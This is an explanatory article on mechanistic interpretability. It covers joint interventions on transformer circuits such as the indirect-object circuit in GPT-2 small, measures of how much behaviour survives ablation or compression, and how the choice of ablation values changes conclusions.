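# Intervening on many neural circuits at once and measuring whether a model's behaviour survives

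## Circuits, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate value in a network, but they cannot understand the computation just by reading millions or billions of numbers. They therefore propose what particular parts do, for example that one part detects a repeated name and another copies the other name. They test the proposal by removing, replacing or strengthening parts while the network runs and checking what it still does. Changing one part at a time is often misleading because several parts may contribute to the same function, so much of this work changes many parts in the same run.

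### From a prompt to a score for the next word

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes a text and scores every word that might come next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

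Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each computes a vector of its own and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

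$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

At the end, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

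Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. The closer the match, the more weight the position gets, and the more the head "attends to" it. The head then sums the weighted value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, so an experimenter can disturb one and leave the other alone. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size.

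Removing a head subtracts its vector from the sum above, but this accounts only for the head's direct contribution to the end of the stream. A head in layer 9 computes its output from what earlier layers have added, so a change in layer 3 alters the input of every later component. The network also rescales the stream before each component processes it (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the whole vector. Measuring the full effect of an intervention therefore requires running the altered network.

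### Components, features and circuits

A component is a part of a network's architecture that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head or a neuron. Components come with the network, so nobody has to search for them, but one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable property of the input. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more features than that, some of them must overlap.

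Researchers usually find features by training a second, smaller network, called a dictionary, on the activations of the model they are studying. The standard kind is the sparse autoencoder, which takes the activations $h$ at one place in the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$. It then uses $z$ to reconstruct $h$ approximately as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of $z$, so that only a few features are active on any one token. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of an MLP and is trained to reproduce that MLP's output. Because it approximates a computation rather than describing a vector at one location, a transcoder can replace the MLP while the model runs.

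The difference matters for tracing how features connect. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one at the same token is a product of two terms:

$$z_{\text{earlier}} \times \left(f_{\text{dec}}^{\text{earlier}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\text{later}}\right).$$

The left-hand term is how active the earlier feature is on this prompt. The bracket compares the direction that the earlier feature writes with the direction that the later one reads. This comparison depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With a sparse autoencoder, the MLP's nonlinearity lies between the two features, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Repeating the calculation backwards from a feature of interest, and following attention heads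 where they carry a feature to another token, gives a feature pathway, a chain of features in successive layers through which information reaches the output.

These dictionaries only estimate a network's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sparse autoencoders with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the features active in late layers closely match single MLP neurons, so features and components are not always distinct. In their tests, only those features corresponded stably to something in the MLP, while the others varied more between training runs. An experiment that switches off a feature therefore assumes that the dictionary has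 found a unit the network uses.

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, proposed to carry out a given behaviour. The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers, needs only two heads, but neither can produce the behaviour alone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a text in which the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appears once and then begins again with "D". At "urs", a previous-token head writes into the residual stream that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an induction head uses this information to attend to "urs" and raises its score as the next token.

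### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The most closely studied circuit is larger. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

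Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the right name is more probable than the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts built from fifteen templates, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive for 99.3% of them. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The difference doesn't account for other words, though, and the average probability of the right name was only 49%.

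The published circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Researchers label each head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Job on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
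| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying when the name movers are gone |

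The four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pick up the repetition signal at the second "John" and write it into the stream at the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name movers. Without that signal, the name movers would have no good basis for favouring one name over the other. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues have since identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adopts that description. The backup heads are evidence that a model can compensate for damage.

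The evidence for some of these roles is stronger than for others. When a name is fed directly through a name mover's copying matrices, the same name is among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues say they did not run further checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. The induction heads also behave unusually here, because they pass on the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout. Ablating any one MLP (replacing its activity with a value that lacks the information it normally carries) did little harm unless it was the first. Ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task without them.

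Wang and colleagues also ran a check that didn't require intervening on the network. If the model relies on spotting the duplicate, a prompt that also repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing about the circuit.

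GPT-2 small is old and, at 124 million parameters, tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it as a test case because its IOI circuit is the best documented. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* chose it because other people had already settled the roles of the heads, so the paper's own choices could not have shaped the result. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) likewise takes the published head groups as its reference, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) runs the task on GPT-2 small and five copies that another group trained from different random seeds. The task can also be used on newer models, as *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) does with LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The published head roles transfer less readily. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output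 did not attend to the two names.

### Changing many parts in one run

The basic experiment is short to describe. Choose a set $S$ of components or features. Run the model on a prompt, the clean input, and record a score such as the logit difference. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace the activations of everything in $S$ with other values and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The effect of the intervention is

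$$s_S(x) = M(\text{untouched run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

where $M$ is the score; Barez and colleagues give this as the definition of activation patching. The new values may be zeros, averages, or activations recorded on a counterfactual input, a matched prompt altered so that the information under study differs. If $S$ has two or more members, the experiment is a joint intervention.

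Wang and colleagues did this with the four S-inhibition heads. They suspected that these heads send two signals to the name movers, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They wrote counterfactual prompts that changed the name, the position or both, and transplanted the output of all four heads from those prompts into the original run. The logit difference started at 3.55. It fell to 2.45 with a random name in the signal, and to −0.99 with the right name but an inverted position. With both inverted it reached −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", although the prompt had not changed. Let $P$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name. Then $2.31P + 0.99T$ approximates all six results, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. This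 is good evidence that the four heads together carry both signals and that position has the larger effect, but it does not show how the heads encode position.

That experiment tested an explanation, because the researchers used a claim about what the heads do to predict the result, and they could have been wrong. Often the prediction is that little will change. If a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the circuit is necessary, ablating it should destroy the behaviour. Wang and colleagues judged their 26 heads along these lines, by faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

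Researchers can also intervene to locate a function without starting from a prior claim. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by testing every head at the last position. They replaced only what each head sends directly to the output, a technique they call path patching, and looked for large changes in the logit difference. Replacing this signal lowered the difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and raised it for 10.7 and 11.10. Such a search yields only candidates, because a large effect shows that something relevant passes through a head but not what the head does with it. A small effect can also mislead. Removing most of the MLPs one at a time does little harm, but removing them together destroys the behaviour.

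The remaining purpose is to change the model, for instance to suppress a behaviour or rewrite a fact. Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, treat location as diagnosis and steering as the intervention that follows it. Unlike an explanation, an edit can succeed without anyone understanding the mechanism, as long as the new behaviour appears and the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues warn against treating successful control as evidence of a correct explanation, or the reverse. Even a mechanism that researchers have confirmed by intervention may not give them reliable control. And a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures, spread over many layers, that represent refusal. That direction may be enough for someone who only wants fewer refusals, but explaining refusal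 also requires looking for the other structures.

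## Measuring what a model retains

After an intervention, a model can keep its average score while getting different questions right, or give the same answers with much lower confidence. Whether its behaviour has survived therefore depends on what the experimenter measures. Much of the evidence about these measures comes from compression, in which engineers shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). Engineers who compress a model change many parts at once and try to preserve its behaviour, so they face the same measurement problem as researchers who ablate everything outside a circuit, even though compression doesn't test a theory of the mechanism.

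### Counting answers

Task accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right, is the coarsest measure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an intervention, but ten right answers have become wrong and ten wrong ones right. Accuracy has not moved, yet 20 answers have changed. *HiFA4* (2026), which describes a low-precision version of attention, gives the relation as

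$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{helps} - \text{hurts}}{N},$$

where "helps" are wrong answers that became right, "hurts" are right answers that became wrong, and $N$ is the number of questions. Accuracy subtracts one count from the other, so equal numbers cancel. The share of individual answers that change adds them, which gives 20% here.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, they found that accuracy moved by no more than about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They also removed the last layers of Llama2-13b, a few at a time, which is close to a joint ablation. Flips on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, although accuracy changed little. Their count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these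 would raise it by roughly 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tasks. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a case very like the worked example. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions as a judge, but accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points because 94 of the changes shifted it in one direction and 96 in the other.

Surprisingly, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, and a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.758 when Llama2-70b was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of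 its wrong ones.

*The Vulnerability Window* turns this into a formula. If $m$ is the original gap between the scores of two options, and quantization adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a gap of $2\sigma$ flips about 2% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization scheme, at least 88.9% of flips involved gaps smaller than that. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same concentration in another model: questions on which its top probability was below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test set but held 86% of the flips from one 4-bit version. Most flips, then, occur where the model was nearly undecided to begin with. They show that the output has moved, but it would be a mistake to read each one as a lost ability,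 and Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips only a warning.

### Scores and probabilities

An answer can also stay the same while the model comes close to changing it. The logit difference registers such a weakened preference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define the logit difference recovered as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference after the intervention}}{\text{logit difference before it}}.$$

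A result of 100% means that the preference is as strong as before the intervention. Above 100% it is stronger, and below zero the model now prefers the wrong answer. Many faithfulness scores for circuits build on this ratio, though some, such as the one in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), first subtract the score of a fully ablated model.

Because the logit difference ignores every token except the right and wrong names, an ablation could lower GPT-2 small's average probability for the right name in the indirect object task from 49% to 1% and still recover 100% of the difference, provided the wrong name's probability fell in the same proportion. The score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of circuit to full model, but the same circuit scored substantially higher when Miller and colleagues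 took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged. When the full model has almost no preference between the names, the denominator is near zero, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied so widely that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. It works on any text and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of this loss. However, the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, and a higher probability on one token can offset a lower probability on another. When Dutta and colleagues plotted the changes token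 by token, quantization looked like symmetric noise added to the log-probabilities. Such noise leaves the average unchanged, however large it is, while the text that the model writes gets worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) cites earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which pruned and quantized models preserved their perplexity but lost other abilities.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities before and after. If $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the altered one,

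$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose that an intervention changes the probabilities of three options from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The terms of the KL divergence are 0.243, −0.046 and −0.092, which sum to about 0.105 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The top answer is the same, so accuracy and the count of changed answers are unaffected. The logit difference between the two leading options falls from 0.69 to 0.13, a recovery of only 19%. The effect on the loss depends on which token comes next in the test text. The loss rises by 0.41 if it is the first option, but falls by 0.15 if it is the second or 0.92 if it is the third. The average of these changes, weighted by the original probabilities, equals the KL divergence.

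KL divergence is never negative, even though single terms in its sum can be, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Changes at different positions therefore can't cancel. This makes it a natural test for any account meant to explain the whole output, such as the weight decomposition that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Real interventions also shift scores while changing few answers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), only 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers about images changed after quantization, but the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores shifted, more so with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit ones.

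The same average KL divergence can mean different numbers of changed tokens in different models and texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. For one model on one kind of text, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, because a small disturbance $\epsilon$ moves the gap between two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL grows as $\epsilon^2$. The factor relating the share of changed tokens to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts. In worked solutions to maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same average KL means fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose. When Felicio compared pairs of copies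 across models and texts, KL put them in the wrong order 10.8% of the time.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, did so in only 1.3% of pairs. It is 0.20 in the example above. Over many tokens, it came close to the share of top tokens that actually changed, with a median ratio of 1.05.

None of these distances shows whether a change improved the model. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that each produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a maths benchmark and changed almost the same share of tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the Wanda method raised it by 4.8. Dutta and colleagues separate measures of capability (accuracy and perplexity) from measures of distance (flips and KL divergence). A researcher testing whether a circuit reproduces the model mainly needs a distance measure, but someone who has edited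 a model for use needs both kinds.

### Restating loss as training compute

A rise in loss of 0.1 nats may be trivial or serious, and the number alone doesn't settle it. Researchers who replace activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction often rescale the loss, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

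Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A value of 1 means no damage, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros. But zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) proposed a more demanding measure, which people now call pretraining compute recovered. Loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, so one can find how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the altered one, and divide that by the compute used to train the original. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.1 nats, an intervention that raised it by 0.1 nats would leave a model equivalent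 to one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the altered model's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Late in training, a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute, so damage that looks negligible as a percentage of loss recovered looks much larger when expressed as compute. This comparison uses only average loss, so it can't distinguish a model that has completely lost one ability from a less trained model that is slightly worse at everything.

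### The intended change and everything else

An experimenter who changes a behaviour has to check whether the target changed as intended, whether the model can still do the same task on other inputs, and whether it keeps its unrelated abilities and still writes fluently. Any one of these checks can fail while the others pass. An ablation might remove a behaviour on the prompts a researcher used to find the circuit but not on prompts worded differently. Mueller and colleagues guard against a related problem by keeping a private test set for indirect object identification, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

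Abilities unrelated to the target task need their own test set because the task's prompts don't measure them. A model could score "Mary" above "John" by the usual margin and be unable to finish any other sentence. Features overlap, so strengthening one can also disturb unrelated behaviour. Even a broad exam is a poor test of these abilities if it scores only the letter of the chosen option. Dutta and colleagues gave Llama2-70b and two quantized versions the prompts of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. The original scored 7.43, and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored 7.06 and 7.02, although their MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit version capitalised the second word of each sentence instead. The researchers acknowledge that their own reading of the replies was subjective.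 Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading.

Measuring fluency also requires having the model generate text. Researchers usually measure KL divergence and loss by feeding the original and altered models the same fixed text and comparing their predictions at each token. The altered model never continues from its own mistakes, and Felicio notes that such measurements can't show how the changes compound.

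Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how much the choice of score can matter. They built on a proposal by Zhao and colleagues that language-related parts of a model's activations interfere with reasoning in the middle layers. They estimated a few directions that distinguish eleven languages, then weakened activity along them in layers 10 to 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened it in layers 20 to 27. They tested the model on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems in each language. They scored each response on whether its answer was correct, whether it was in the language of the problem, and whether it met both criteria.

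| Intervention | Correct answer | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the reference dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full reference dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Editing ten directions gave the highest accuracy, but about a fifth of the responses were no longer in the right language, and joint success fell by 8.8 points. Editing one direction raised joint success by 1.6 points. Of 37 configurations, twelve improved accuracy and only three improved joint success. Punglia and colleagues chose the one-direction edit on the same problems that they used to score it, so its small advantage needs to be confirmed on new problems. They also cut responses off at 512 tokens, a limit that 78.8% of the unaltered model's Telugu responses reached. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from answers that fit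 within the limit only because they are in another language.

They then tried to get the same gain without editing activations. They left each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English. Accuracy on nine languages rose by 1.78 points, while joint success fell by 40.49. The score can therefore rise without better reasoning in the original language. In GLM-Z1, another of the models, adding an instruction to answer in the problem's language restored most of the lost joint success.

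### Comparing with a matched random intervention

Almost any large disturbance to a network changes its output. If ablating ten chosen heads lowers accuracy by eight points, but ablating ten random heads lowers it by seven, the result is little evidence that the chosen heads are special. Similarly, keeping unrelated abilities intact is little evidence of a precise intervention if random interventions of the same size also keep them intact. The random control should match the real intervention in the number of parts, their layers and the size of the change, and researchers should repeat it with several random choices. They should also rerun the untouched model, because a restart, a different batch size or different software can alter some of its decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures this drift separately.

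Felicio compared compression with random Gaussian noise in the weights. At the same KL divergence, the compression methods moved the gap between the top two tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as the noise did, so most of the changed decisions don't need to be explained by what a particular method removes. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, returning selected groups of weights to 8 bits seemed to help on some questions, but the gains for individual questions did not exceed those of both shuffled controls.

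Matching only the number of parts can make the control too easy. Punglia and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the language from Qwen2.5's activations with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% when they removed ten language directions and stayed at 100% when they removed ten random ones. Removing the ten directions along which activations vary most, chosen without any information about language, lowered accuracy to 36.4%, so the comparison with random directions doesn't show that the language directions are specific to language. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually carries very little of the activity, so removing it barely disturbs the model. A classifier retrained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the information was still there. None of the 37 configurations they tested on maths problems used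 random directions, so the 1.6-point gain lacks this control.

Sometimes a control should match the damage to accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tests whether quantization makes models more likely to change their answer when the options are reordered. A model that has become worse in general will also do this more often, so the paper simulates one by replacing a share of the original model's answers with random options until accuracy falls to the quantized model's level. Both quantized models tested changed their answers less often than this baseline. The paper describes this as weak evidence against a separate effect of quantization, because real models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, unlike random replacements.

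## What replaces the removed signal

A researcher can't remove a head or a neuron from a running network without replacing its output, because later components still require a value there. The choice of replacement partly determines what the experiment measures, so two researchers who ablate the same head with different values can disagree about whether the model depends on it.

### Choosing a value

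Zero ablation replaces the activity with zeros. It needs no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning for most components. If a head writes roughly the same large vector on every prompt, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the part that varies by prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, offers zero ablation for cases without a matched pair of inputs and describes it as "OOD by construction". OOD (out of distribution) means that the network receives activations unlike those it has in normal use.

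Mean ablation replaces a component's activity with its average over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the activity from a run on another prompt, usually a counterfactual input. Both remove only what varies across the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but not the language, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence do the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ only slightly when searching for what a component tracks. To test a whole circuit, the prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

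Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose to compute the replacement instead. Optimal ablation sets a component $A$ to the constant that does the least damage on a task $D$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original model's output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when $A$ has the value $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. There is no closed formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The exact optimum can't do worse than any other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt, even a random one, because the average result over many constants can't be better than the result of the best constant. This proof doesn't cover values from a matched counterfactual prompt, because they depend on the original prompt and may give away information about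 it.

A unit that is always +1 or −1 shows what can go wrong with the other rules. Suppose that its activity $x$ takes each value on half of the prompts. Its mean is 0, which never occurs naturally, so mean and zero ablation both put it in a state that later layers have never met. Suppose also that in one network a later unit passes $x$ on unchanged, while in another it computes $x^2$. The square is 1 on every prompt, so the second network doesn't use the sign at all, and removing the sign should do no harm. If the loss is the squared change in the later unit's output, the average damage is:

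| Replacement for $x$ | Later unit computes $x$ | Later unit computes $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled at random (+1 or −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 (the constant is 0) | 0 (the constant is +1 or −1) |

In the first network, resampling does twice the necessary damage because it supplies the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than supplying no sign. In the second network, mean ablation makes an unused sign look important.

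Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation: deletion, the loss of information the model needed, and spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement value. That value can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give it contradictory information of a kind that didn't occur in training. They measured both kinds on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling from a random prompt of the same task, and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. All four methods remove all of the component's information about the particular prompt, so they attribute the other three methods' entire excess loss to spoofing. On that reading, the replacement value causes about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation produces for a typical component.

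The order of importance also changed with the replacement. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from matched counterfactual prompts, because these fit the surrounding context well. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. In a test of one feature in one layer of one model, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that the head identified as driving the feature changed with the method. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* places the different replacements on a single dose scale.

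### Choosing the place and the direction

Ablating a component changes its output for every later component, whereas ablating a connection changes it for only one. Connections can be ablated separately because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace one term in the input to one later head and leave that term unchanged for all the others. In a case Heimersheim and Nanda describe, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might act directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Ablating whole components gives the same result in both cases, but ablating the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them. A still finer method isolates entire paths from input to output, though their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

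An experimenter also chooses the token positions at which to ablate each head. A previous-token head belongs to the indirect object circuit only at the word after the first "John". A strict test keeps the head intact there and ablates it at every other position, while a lenient test keeps it intact everywhere.

The last choice is the direction of the replacement. Noising inserts counterfactual values into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour, while denoising inserts clean values into a counterfactual run to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can rank the same parts differently when those parts depend on or back up one another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)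 recommends running both, because changing the output by intervening on some parts doesn't show that the model needs them or that no others could do the same job.

Denoising is also a weaker test of a complete circuit than it seems. The clean value of a late head comes from a run in which every earlier component was intact, including those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring the circuit's heads therefore lets in clean information through connections the circuit supposedly doesn't need. To prevent this, a researcher can start from the clean prompt and ablate every connection outside the circuit.

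The replacement value also matters in denoising, because it determines what has to be restored. Li and Janson repeated an experiment that locates where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. The original method hides the subject by adding random noise to its tokens, then restores a few layers at a time. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. In the middle layers, which probably contribute little, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore distinguished more sharply between the layers that mattered and those that didn't.

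### Three published circuits

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same choices. They then retested three of the published circuits.

Wang and colleagues described their indirect object circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads, using means over prompts with three different names. The circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in their test. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches the circuit's description more closely, and the typical score rose to nearly 150%. The higher score isn't a better result, because either the omitted connections normally reduce the preference for the right name or the replacement values increase it. Scores fell when ablation was applied at every position and rose when the mean was computed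 over more prompts.

Another circuit completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. In the published test, it ranked the right name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The result dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues also ablated the circuit's parts at positions that its description leaves out, so those parts probably contribute significantly at those positions. When they ablated connections, replacing the signals with mean values gave a much higher score than replacing them with resampled values.

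For the third circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, the choice of replacement value greatly changed the outcome. Replacing the whole model's activity with means leaves accuracy at about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. Values resampled from an athlete in another sport push the model towards that sport, and the circuit's accuracy with them was 0%. The original study was designed to find where the model retrieves the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

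These differences remain even when the correct mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues examined Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training. One outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they used resampling (or an approximation of it), while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the searches used the same kind of ablation as the reference circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

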